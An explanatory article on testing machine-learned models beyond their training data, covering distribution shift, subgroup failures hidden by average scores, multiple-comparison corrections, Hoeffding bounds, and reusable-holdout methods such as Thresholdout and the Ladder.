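# Testing learned models on properties and data they were not fitted to

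## Fitting a model and testing it

A learned model is a formula or computer program with adjustable numbers that are set by a computation on data rather than by a programmer. Spam filters, chatbots and the neural networks that now forecast weather are all learned models. The computation reduces one measure of error on one collection of data. A low final error on that data is therefore expected, and on its own it is weak evidence about other data or any other aspect of the model's behaviour. Better evidence requires separate tests.

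Bill Highleyman outlined much of the basic method for fitting and testing a model in his 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and he sent his data to other researchers by post (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). The American defence research agency DARPA made the method standard in the late 1980s, when it needed a way to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. It published data for building models and scored the models on data their builders had not seen. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split of the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

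### Parameters and loss

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. A straight line has two, its slope and its height at zero; a small chatbot has a few billion. To set them, the modeller picks a loss, which is a function that turns a prediction and the correct answer into a penalty. Squared error is a common choice: a prediction of 2.1 where the answer is 2.0 costs 0.1² = 0.01. Fitting, or training, means searching for parameter values that make the average penalty small:

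average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct answer, ℓ the loss and n the number of cases. For a straight line with squared error, algebra gives the best parameter values directly. For a neural network, a computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

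The modeller wants a low average error over the training distribution, the whole population of cases from which the data came. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this average the expected error, and the average over a particular set of evaluation data the empirical error. The empirical error on the training data is usually lower than the expected error, because the search picked the parameters to suit those cases. For example, a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, and so fit the measurement mistakes too.

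### Training, validation and test sets

Modellers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters, the validation set to choose between candidate models, and the test set to estimate the chosen model's error.

The validation set is for choosing hyperparameters, which are settings that fitting handles badly. Course notes from Duke University use the degree of a polynomial as an example. The coefficients are real numbers, which a computer can adjust in small steps, but the degree is a whole number, so there is no gradient to follow. Comparing training losses across degrees would not help either, because a higher-degree polynomial can match any lower-degree one, so its best fit never has a higher training loss. The usual way to choose hyperparameters is to fit several candidates and keep the one with the lowest error on the validation set.

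Choosing the model that scores best on a validation set is a weak form of fitting. Suppose twenty classifiers all have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated errors. On 500 validation cases, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and the best score will typically be a little over 83%. The classifier with that score is no better than the others, and the extra three points come from picking the maximum. The effect is weaker than that of training because a choice among a thousand candidates reveals at most ten bits of information about the validation set.

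Choosing hyperparameters by their validation error can still lead to a setting that does worse on new data than one tried earlier. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for this loss in published records of hyperparameter searches. They checked whether any setting that had led on validation data earlier in a search had a lower error on separate test data than the final choice. Among searches that had measurably improved test performance at some point, about 60% showed no such loss, but in about 10% the final choice did worse on the test data than the first setting tried. One collection of searches showed almost no loss, while two others showed some loss in more than half their searches. Decisions about preparing the data, such as how to fill in missing values, carry the same risk if the modeller makes them by looking at scores. *Beyond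 algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) places this overfitting one level above the overfitting of parameters, and adds that it may become visible only after a modeller has tried many settings.

Strictly, held-out data are data that influenced neither the fitting nor the choice of model. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score on such data estimates the expected error only if the data are independent of the model, the cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Repeated use of one test set weakens its independence from the model, though theory can bound how much. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe success on such a test as a contract about the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract is useful, but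 it doesn't cover the model's other properties or its performance on data from other distributions.

Some developers of language models now apply the same discipline to whole benchmarks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, separates the benchmarks its developers monitored from a suite they did not use to make decisions, and finds that gains on the monitored benchmarks largely carried over to that suite. For the successor model, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists four benchmarks that the developers did not run before release. By contrast, *Tulu 3* (2024) compares MATH, a mathematics benchmark its developers monitored, with one they did not, and concludes that they overfit to MATH to some extent. A benchmark held out for one model may have been used in fitting another, and the OLMo 2 developers say they cannot vouch that their held-out suite was also held out for the models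 they compare theirs with.

### Distribution shift

A test set drawn at random from the same source as the training set does not test how a model performs under changed conditions. The model may later be used on patients from another hospital, data from a later year, or objects larger than any in training. These cases come from an unseen distribution. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) and much of the field call the mismatch between this distribution and the training distribution "distribution shift".

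*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) measured how many test points from a random split lie inside the region that the training points enclose. Across its eight data sets, the share ranged from 46.0% to 99.6% in a simplified set of coordinates that kept 99% of the variation. The share depends on the coordinates, and for one data set it fell to 1.3% when all 14 features were used. To force the models to extrapolate, the researchers removed the points in roughly the top tenth of one feature at a time from the training data and tested the models on those points. Every method that relied on a single model then did worse on all eight data sets than it had on the standard splits.

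A shift does not necessarily hurt performance, though. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, measures the effect of a shift as the gap between performance on the unseen distribution and performance in a comparable setting without the shift. It includes data sets with large gaps and leaves out others whose real shifts caused no large drop, so its average gap probably overstates the effect of a typical shift.

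"Unseen" is also a matter of degree. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) separates new instances of tasks in the training data from tasks missing from it, and grades the missing tasks by distance. On its scale of similarity in the abilities required, missing subtasks score 0.74 and missing categories 0.29. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of many commercial models, so *OODBench* (2026) treats a drop in performance as the sign that its images are unfamiliar to closed models. This is a reasonable guess, but harder images would also cause a drop, and the same drop can't then be used to measure how much unfamiliarity reduces performance.

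### Four kinds of test

A tester can change the property being measured as well as the data. A property is anything one wants to know about a model's behaviour, such as its accuracy, stability, or calibration (how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right). A metric is the formula that turns the model's outputs into a number for one property. It can differ from the loss, but a new formula does not by itself make a new test. If a team trains a classifier on one measure of error and then picks the version with the best accuracy, it has fitted accuracy as well. A quantity is fitted if training or the choice between models directly reduced its error, and a property is held out if it played no part in either.

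Crossing this distinction with the one between familiar and unseen data gives four kinds of test. The cells state what success shows.

| | Training distribution (new cases) | Unseen distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitted quantity** | The fit carries over to new cases of the familiar kind, so the model has done more than store its data. | The fit also survives this particular shift. Other shifts remain open. |
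| **Held-out property** | On familiar cases, the model is right about something that neither training nor selection rewarded. | The model is right in an unrewarded respect under changed conditions. This is the hardest success to get by accident, but it covers one property and one shift. |

Most published scores belong in the top left cell. The other three cells usually need a purpose-built test, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stress test. For example, the tester may draw cases from a deliberately altered distribution, or change an input in a way that should not affect the answer and check whether the answer changes.

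### A pendulum

An example small enough to check by hand fills all four cells. For small swings, the period T of a pendulum (the time it takes to swing out and back) depends on its length L as T = 2π√(L/g). With g = 9.81 m/s² this comes to T = 2.006√L, in seconds and metres. Suppose a modeller who does not know the law measures the period, without error, at L = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and fits a quadratic. Three points fix its three coefficients:

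T ≈ 0.395 + 2.484L − 0.872L²

The training loss is zero. At new lengths inside the range, the curve is still fairly accurate. It is 3.4% too low at 0.3 m and 1.7% too high at 0.75 m, and its worst error is about 4.5%, near 0.2 m.

The modeller fitted only periods, so the slope, which is the increase in period per extra metre of length, is a held-out property. At 1.0 m the curve gives the exact period, but its slope is 0.74 s/m instead of the true 1.00 s/m. A clockmaker who used the curve to slow a one-metre pendulum slightly would add about a third more length than needed.

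Beyond the fitted range, the curve's predictions are badly wrong. The curve peaks at about 1.4 m, falls to zero near 3.0 m, and at 4 m predicts a period of −3.6 s, when the true period is 4.0 s. Its slope there is −4.5 s/m, compared with a true slope of 0.50 s/m.

The problem lies in the form of the curve, so measuring more carefully at the three original lengths would not have exposed it. If the modeller had tried T = aLᵇ instead, the same measurements would have given a = 2.006 and b = 0.5, which predict the right period at 4 m. Both curves have zero training loss, so the modeller could not use the loss to choose between them. *TabularMath* (2026) offers a rough parallel, using tables of numbers generated by a known calculation. PySR, a program that searches for explicit formulas, averaged 76.5% accuracy on queries with inputs inside the training range and 69.8% on queries with inputs outside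 it. No formula-based method lost more than 9 points. However, the shift in inputs was mild, much smaller than going from one metre to four.

A model can succeed in one cell and fail in another. For example, a model that equals the true law plus a small ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000L), predicts the period to within a hundredth of a second at every length, including lengths it was not fitted to, but its slope is wrong by up to 10 s/m.

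### When a property stops being held out

Suppose the modeller notices the bad slope at 1.0 m, adds it to the loss, and switches to a cubic so that the model has four coefficients to fit four conditions.

| | Truth | Quadratic | Cubic, slope at 1.0 m fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period at 0.3 m (s) | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Period at 0.75 m (s) | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| Slope at 1.0 m (s/m) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
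| Slope at 0.1 m (s/m) | 3.17 | 2.31 | 2.52 |
| Period at 4 m (s) | 4.0 | −3.6 | 20.4 |

The slope at 1.0 m is now exact because the fit required it, so it no longer tests whether the curve has the right shape. The slope at 0.1 m is still a test, and the cubic still fails it, though less badly than the quadratic. A property closely related to a fitted one is only partly held out. A modeller who used the periods at 0.3 and 0.75 m as validation data would choose the cubic, which would more than double the error at 4 m.

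Adding a property to the loss may well be right, since it usually improves that property, but the modeller then needs a new test. Selecting among fitted models has the same effect in a weaker form. If the modeller fits ten curves and keeps the one with the best slope, a good slope is partly the result of that selection.

In *Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026) report giving their Tamil language model several rounds of extra training aimed at known weaknesses. This improved its answers to some of the targeted probe questions. They then graded replies to 50 everyday prompts that had been kept out of the training. The version from before those rounds, the version from after them and a control all averaged between 21 and 22.3 usable replies. The differences were not detectable, though such a small set could have missed a modest gain. The released model also chose the expected tool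 on all 25 prompts in another set, but Kumaresan and colleagues warn that they had used that set to help choose the model.

### Why the fit still matters

A model must fit the data well before anyone can claim that it has the right relation between its inputs and outputs. A curve with the true pendulum law would match the periods at 0.3 and 0.75 m up to measurement noise, so a large error there counts against a curve even if it gets other things right. A badly fitting model can get other things right by luck. The straight line T = 1.003 + 1.003L has exactly the true period and slope at 1.0 m, but its period at 0.1 m is 74% too high. Someone who tested only the slope at 1.0 m would rate this line above the quadratic.

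A small error on the fitted data does not show that a model will be accurate elsewhere. The quadratic had zero training loss and still predicted −3.6 s. Of two models, the one with the smaller error on a fitted quantity may even be the worse one to use. In *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Morrow, Gardner and Deringer (2022) describe two learned force fields for silicon. The one with the lower energy error on liquid silicon failed when researchers ran a simulation with it.

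## How an average score can hide a systematic failure

A model can fail badly on cases from the training distribution and still have a high score there. An average score combines results on every kind of case in the test set, and each kind counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If the test set divides into groups, then

overall accuracy = Σ w₉ × a₉

where a₉ is the accuracy on group g and w₉ is that group's share of the test cases. The shares depend on how someone collected the data. They may not match how often each group turns up in use, or how much a mistake on it costs.

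### Two models and two groups

Suppose group 1 makes up 95% of a test set and group 2 the other 5%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 40% | 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 40 = 93.2% |
| Model B | 92% | 90% | 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 90 = 91.9% |

On 1,000 cases, model A makes 68 errors and model B makes 81, so model A ranks first. But model A gets 30 of the 50 cases in group 2 wrong, while model B gets only five of them wrong.

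Model B overtakes Model A once group 2 makes up more than about 7.4% of the cases, and on an even mix it would score 91% to Model A's 68%. A model could even get every case in group 2 wrong and still have an overall accuracy of 93.2%, if it got 98.1% of group 1 right. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call this kind of masking "distributional concealment".

### Worst-group accuracy

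The simplest remedy is to report the lowest accuracy on any group, known as worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports it on three data sets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" tend to appear when it does.

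| Data set | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These classifiers were at least 99.9% accurate on the training data, even on their worst group, so breaking down only the training results by group would have shown no problem.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained classifiers to reduce the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. With a strong penalty on large parameters, ordinary training and this method produced a real pair of classifiers much like Models A and B. On CelebA, the classifier with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 95.8%, but only 37.8% on its worst group. The one trained to reduce the highest group loss averaged 93.5%, with 86.7% on its worst group. Choosing the classifier with the higher average would gain 2.3 points overall but lose 49 on the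 worst group. However, the second classifier was fitted to do well on its worst group, and a good result on the listed groups doesn't show how it does on groups that nobody listed.

How groups are weighted in an average can affect the score more than which model is used. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training on CelebA averages 95.3% when each group is weighted by its share of the training data and 81.2% when all groups are weighted equally. The worst group scores 44.9%.

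### Groups that nobody labelled

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a label for each case's group, and medical data often lack the relevant labels. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is a tube that treats the condition, so the patients who most need a diagnosis are those without one.

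The radiologist then labelled the test cases by whether they had a drain, and about 80% of the pneumothorax cases did. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. If all three figures used the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be the weighted mean, about 0.91. The comparison sets therefore probably differed somewhat, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is still large.

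It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the model using the drain as a clue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and that radiologists often miss them too. Either way, the overall figure is a poor guide to how the model would do on untreated patients.

Several methods can find such groups, but each can miss some. Experts can list and label the important subtypes in advance, but they may leave one out. They can also search the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but a rare pattern is easy to miss. A program can cluster cases by the model's internal features. In the pneumothorax data, this gave a high-error cluster in which 17% of the cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. The same method failed to separate the relevant groups in a set of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest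 X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clusters of internal features may not reveal failures caused by irrelevant variation, because training encourages networks to discard that variation.

Even with good records, a tester has to break the results down by the right attribute. In a test of retinopathy detection from eye images, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found a 43% gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80. The gap between the sexes was 3%, so a tester who compared only the sexes would have found little wrong.

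Hidden subgroups do not always cause failures. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial model for pneumothorax on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. They compared its performance across subgroups defined by features such as drains, fractures and the patient's position, and treated a difference in AUC above 0.05 as clinically significant. The model's overall AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it was non-inferior in every subgroup. So a model can detect pneumothorax without depending on drains, but testing by subgroup is needed to find out whether a particular model depends on them.

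### Behavioural tests of language models

A tester can also write the cases for a group instead of searching for them in existing data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method called CheckList. The tester draws up a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are types of test. A minimum functionality test uses many simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing the name of a city. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame." to a complaint, which should not make its sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests do not need the correct answer for the original text, so testers can run them on unlabelled data.

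Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Google's classifier failed 90.4% of the time and the other two failed every time. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The two models had almost identical benchmark accuracies, but their failure rates on specific tests differed.

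| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Failures: life before or after becoming something | 100% | 0% |
| Failures: "is" or "used to be" | 61.8% | 96.8% |

The failure rate on such tests can differ greatly from the failure rate in use. The examples in one test share a template, so a single flaw can make a model fail all of them, and users may rarely write such sentences. The grid exposes flaws but does not measure how much each one matters. Testers' conventions can also create failures. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a research model's prediction as neutral if it gave a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds. That convention may account for part of the research models' failure rates of over 80% on neutral sentences.

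These classifiers are now old, but the results of much newer models are also uneven. *WebTestBench* (2026) had AI agents look for defects in web applications. On one of its three measures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5.1 overall and trails it in three of the four categories:

| | Functionality | Constraint | Interaction | Content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.0 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 38.2 | 46.8 |
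| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.5 | 66.7 | 41.4 | 30.7 | 49.2 |

No single weighting of the four categories gives both overall scores, so the benchmark must average in some other way, perhaps application by application. A reader could not work out the other columns from the last one alone.

*GUITestScape* (2026) tests how well agents find faults in graphical interfaces. At one stage of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored about 96 and 97 in two categories but 63 in another, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes similar clusters of failures in everyday office tasks. GPT-5.5 was generally good at breaking tasks into steps and using tools, but it produced valid-looking calendar files that ignored attendees' conflicts. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave plausible but wrong answers when asked which code change had introduced a feature. Yet public leaderboards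 rarely break their scores down by group, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Averaging over difficulty

Some difficulties also appear more often than others in test sets. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, argued that language data sets contain too many common sentences. They used a language model to find the less likely sentences in existing data sets and moved them into the test sets. On a task of turning questions into database queries, one model's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 66.0%, a 59% increase in its error rate. Error rates on two other tasks rose by 93% and 33%. Moving the rare sentences also removed them from the training data, so these figures combine the effects of changing the test set and changing the training data.

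Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, separate out the effect of the test's weights. They give every item a difficulty z from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and treat a benchmark as a distribution of items along this scale. For two models, let Δ(z) be the difference between their expected scores on items of difficulty z. The benchmark's score difference is the average of Δ over its own items. What a user wants is the average over some target distribution of difficulties, and Sun and colleagues prove that the two can't be too far apart:

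|benchmark difference − target difference| ≤ L × W

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to match the target distribution. L is the steepest rate at which Δ changes with difficulty. If two models differ by the same amount at every difficulty, L is zero and the mix of items has no effect on the comparison.

For example, take a benchmark with four items, at difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. An even spread would put them at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The items would have to move by 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.075, an average of 0.15, which is W. Suppose a new model is 16 points worse than an old one at difficulty 0, and the gap changes steadily until the new model is 24 points better at difficulty 1. L is then 0.4, so the benchmark can distort the difference between the models by at most 0.06, or 6 points. Here the distortion is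 the full 6 points, because the new model scores 2 points lower on the benchmark but would score 4 points higher on an even spread. An observed lead of more than L × W could not reverse on an even spread.

Sun and colleagues then estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 popular benchmarks. For most benchmarks they ran 12 language models of widely varying ability on every item, but for tasks that need agents they used existing results. They fitted a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a W of at least 0.10 relative to a uniform spread. The mathematics benchmark MATH-500 had a W of 0.164, so it could distort the difference between two models with an L of 0.4 by up to 6.6 points. The actual distortion for most pairs of models may be much smaller.

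The figure of ten also depends on the choice of a uniform target. Sun and colleagues defend it as a default for someone who doesn't know where on the scale two models differ. They argue that, for a fixed average of Δ over the whole scale, a uniform target is the only one under which the measured difference never falls below that average, wherever the differences lie. The argument assumes that equal stretches of the scale deserve equal weight, but the scale comes from the fitted formula, and stretching one end of it would change which benchmarks look uniform. It also assumes that the user knows nothing about the intended use. A company whose customers mostly ask easy questions should weight those questions more, and Sun and colleagues agree that an uneven benchmark is fine if it matches its purpose.

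Gaps in difficulty between items can also hide changes in a model. The four-item benchmark has nothing between 0.3 and 0.8, so a model could improve greatly on questions of difficulty 0.4 to 0.7 without any change in its score. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement covers a stretch no wider than the largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect it more often than it raises false alarms, even if the same items are run again. If the stretch is wider than the largest gap, enough repeats will reveal the improvement. A decline inside a gap could go unnoticed for the same reason.

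Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. The widest, 0.217, was in AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, but HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 items, had a gap of 0.165. The worst case requires a change that stops exactly at the edges of the gap. Real changes probably spill over to neighbouring difficulties, where a benchmark might detect them.

### Small slices and chance

A good objection to much of this evidence is that some slices, meaning subsets of cases that share some feature, will look bad by chance, because a test set contains a great many slices and most of them are small. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of case, and someone divides 5,000 test cases into 100 slices of 50. Any one slice has only a 2.5% chance of showing an accuracy of 80% or less, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 92%. The problem is worse when people search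 over combinations of features, because ten yes-or-no features define 1,160 slices with up to three conditions each.

The standard remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of slices. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 100 slices, each slice must be tested at a threshold of 0.05%. In the example, a slice of 50 would then need at least 14 errors to count as a failure, compared with 10 if it were the only slice tested. Less strict corrections limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, which is suitable when someone will check those slices anyway.

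A stricter threshold requires more data. The table gives the approximate number of cases a slice needs for an 80% chance of flagging a real weakness, if accuracy elsewhere is 90%.

| True accuracy on the slice | Only slice tested | One of 100 slices tested |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 250 | 660 |
| 80% | 70 | 175 |
| 70% | 20 | 50 |

A random test set needs about 3,500 cases for a slice that makes up 5% of it to have 175. This favours choosing a few important slices in advance and collecting extra cases for them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking the relevant subsets of the test data so that they can be evaluated separately.

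Large failures are still easy to detect after the correction. Model A made 30 errors in 50 cases, far more than the 14 required. The evidence for this failure is much stronger than the evidence for its lead in the overall ranking. Model A leads by 1.3 points on 1,000 cases, and the difference between the two models' scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points if their errors are unrelated.

Another safeguard is to search for slices with high error rates in one part of the data and test them on another. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists slices that an automatic search found in language-model results, including one with a 95% error rate, and treats them as candidates rather than confirmed findings. It also warns that a high error rate in a slice defined by three conditions does not show that each condition contributes to the errors.

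Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether chance could explain differences in accuracy between subclasses. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday images with 20 broad classes of five subclasses each, and trained a model on the broad classes only. Its accuracy on some subclasses was more than 30 percentage points below its accuracy on the broad class as a whole. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each broad class and measured again, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of the original variation came from real differences between the subclasses.

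Small slices can also make a model look better than it is. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on simulated survey respondents, warns that a subgroup with 30 human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction. A model that gets 27 of 30 cases right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

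## What theory says a held-out score can guarantee

Learning theory limits how far a test score can be from a model's accuracy on the whole population. The limit holds for any model and any distribution, as long as the test cases are drawn independently from the distribution of interest and nobody used the test results to choose the models. In practice, developers often do use test results to choose models, and deployed models often face cases from a different distribution than the test cases.

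### The basic guarantee

Give each test case a 1 if the model gets it right and a 0 if it does not. The measured accuracy is the average of these n numbers, and the true accuracy is their expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how often an average of independent, bounded numbers lands far from its expected value. For numbers between 0 and 1, it gives

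P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To turn this into a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to the risk δ that one is willing to accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69 and ε is √(3.69/20,000) = 0.0136, so there is at least a 95% chance that the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Halving this margin takes four times as many cases. The margin does not depend on the number of parameters, the training method or the difficulty of the task.

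The margin is conservative because it has to hold for every possible accuracy. For a model with about 90% accuracy, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only 0.6 points on the same test set.

If a tester scores many models, one of them may get an unrepresentative score by bad luck. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which is also the reasoning behind the Bonferroni correction for slices. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the result for k models:

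P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

| Models, all fixed in advance | Margin with 10,000 cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

The margin grows slowly with k because it depends on k only through log k. If all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values, the model with the top score is at most 4.6 points worse than the best model in the set.

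### What the conditions rule out

Test sets often contain fewer independent results than examples. Suppose 10,000 X-rays come from 1,000 patients with ten images each, and the model gets either all or none of a patient's images right. The test then contains only 1,000 independent results, and the margin for one model is 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Questions written from a shared template cause the same problem.

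The guarantee also covers only the average the tester computed. To get a guarantee for one group, the tester has to apply the formula to that group's cases alone. For a group of 50 cases, such as group 2 in the example of models A and B, the margin is 19 points.

### Choosing models in the light of earlier scores

The margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models holds only if developers fixed all 1,000 before seeing any score. But they usually test a model, look at the result, change something and test again. This practice, called adaptive reuse, makes the later models depend on the particular cases in the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to them.

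One can try to repair the argument by counting every model the developer might have tested. Suppose each test reveals only whether a model passed some mark. Then there are two possible second models, one for each answer, four possible third models, and so on, for a total of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ over 1,000 rounds. Summing over all of them gives a valid margin, but with 10,000 cases it is about 19 points, because the margin now depends on the number of rounds itself rather than on its logarithm.

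A margin of 19 points is an upper limit, and the real error could be much smaller. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how large it can get. In a yes-or-no task, the attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each scores close to 50%, and about half score slightly higher by luck. The attacker keeps those and submits a final list made of their majority answer to each question. Because each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, the vote adds up these small advantages. With 10,000 test cases, the final list would score about 57%, although the attacker knows nothing about the task and would get 50% on new cases. The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of random lists and n is the number of test cases.

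An analyst can also cause this unintentionally. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a common way of building a classifier. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 attributes, and filled everything with random noise, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, then dropped any whose correlation in the held-out data was weak or had the opposite sign. The classifier combined the 500 remaining attributes that had the strongest correlations in the training data.

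The classifier scored over 63% on both the training data and the held-out data, so comparing the two scores would have shown no sign of overfitting. The held-out data had been used only twice, to check the attributes and to score the classifier, but the check covered 10,000 attributes. According to Dwork and colleagues, splitting the data in several different ways (cross-validation) would not have helped, because the same cases would still have been used both to select the attributes and to test the result.

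### The reusable holdout

Collecting new test data after every look at the results would solve the problem, but it is expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed restricting what the analyst learns from the held-out data instead. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst study the training data freely but stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each quantity that the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, it does the following:

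1. It computes the average on the training data and the average on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

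The noise provides differential privacy, which was first developed to protect people's records. It means that changing any single case in the data would hardly change the probability of any answer. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual cases can't fit a model to their peculiarities. This protection weakens only gradually over a sequence of questions, even if each question depends on earlier answers.

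Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, n, as long as the number of questions on which the analyst has overfitted the training data grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* reports that n cases can support exponentially many questions fixed in advance, but only about n adaptive questions without protection and about n² with the reusable holdout.

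On the noise data, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. Its reported accuracies were off by at most about 4 points, the threshold used in the experiment. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The settings in these experiments were much looser than the proof requires. With the smallest possible budget, the theorem's constants require almost 7 million held-out cases to answer 1,000 questions within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the theoretical values are not meant for direct use, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes partly from the experiments.

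### The Ladder

A competition needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm therefore compares each new submission's score with the best published score. If the new score is higher by more than a set step, the algorithm rounds it and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 1 point, submissions scoring 80.0%, 80.6%, 81.3% and 81.2% would produce the published scores 80, 80, 81 and 81.

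The published score can change only about 100 times with a step of 1 point, however many submissions arrive. To describe everything a competitor has learned, it is enough to list when the changes happened and what the new scores were. The number of possible histories is therefore far smaller than 2ᵏ, and the earlier method of adding up the chances of error over every model that might have been submitted gives a useful result. With a suitable step, the error is at most of the order of

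(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Under Blum and Hardt's full formula, with 10,000 cases and a step of 5 or 6 points, the published best score is within about 16 points of the true best score after 1,000 submissions and within about 19 after a million. These margins are too wide to separate similar models, but they hardly grow as submissions accumulate, whereas the margin for unrestricted feedback would pass 100 points long before a million submissions.

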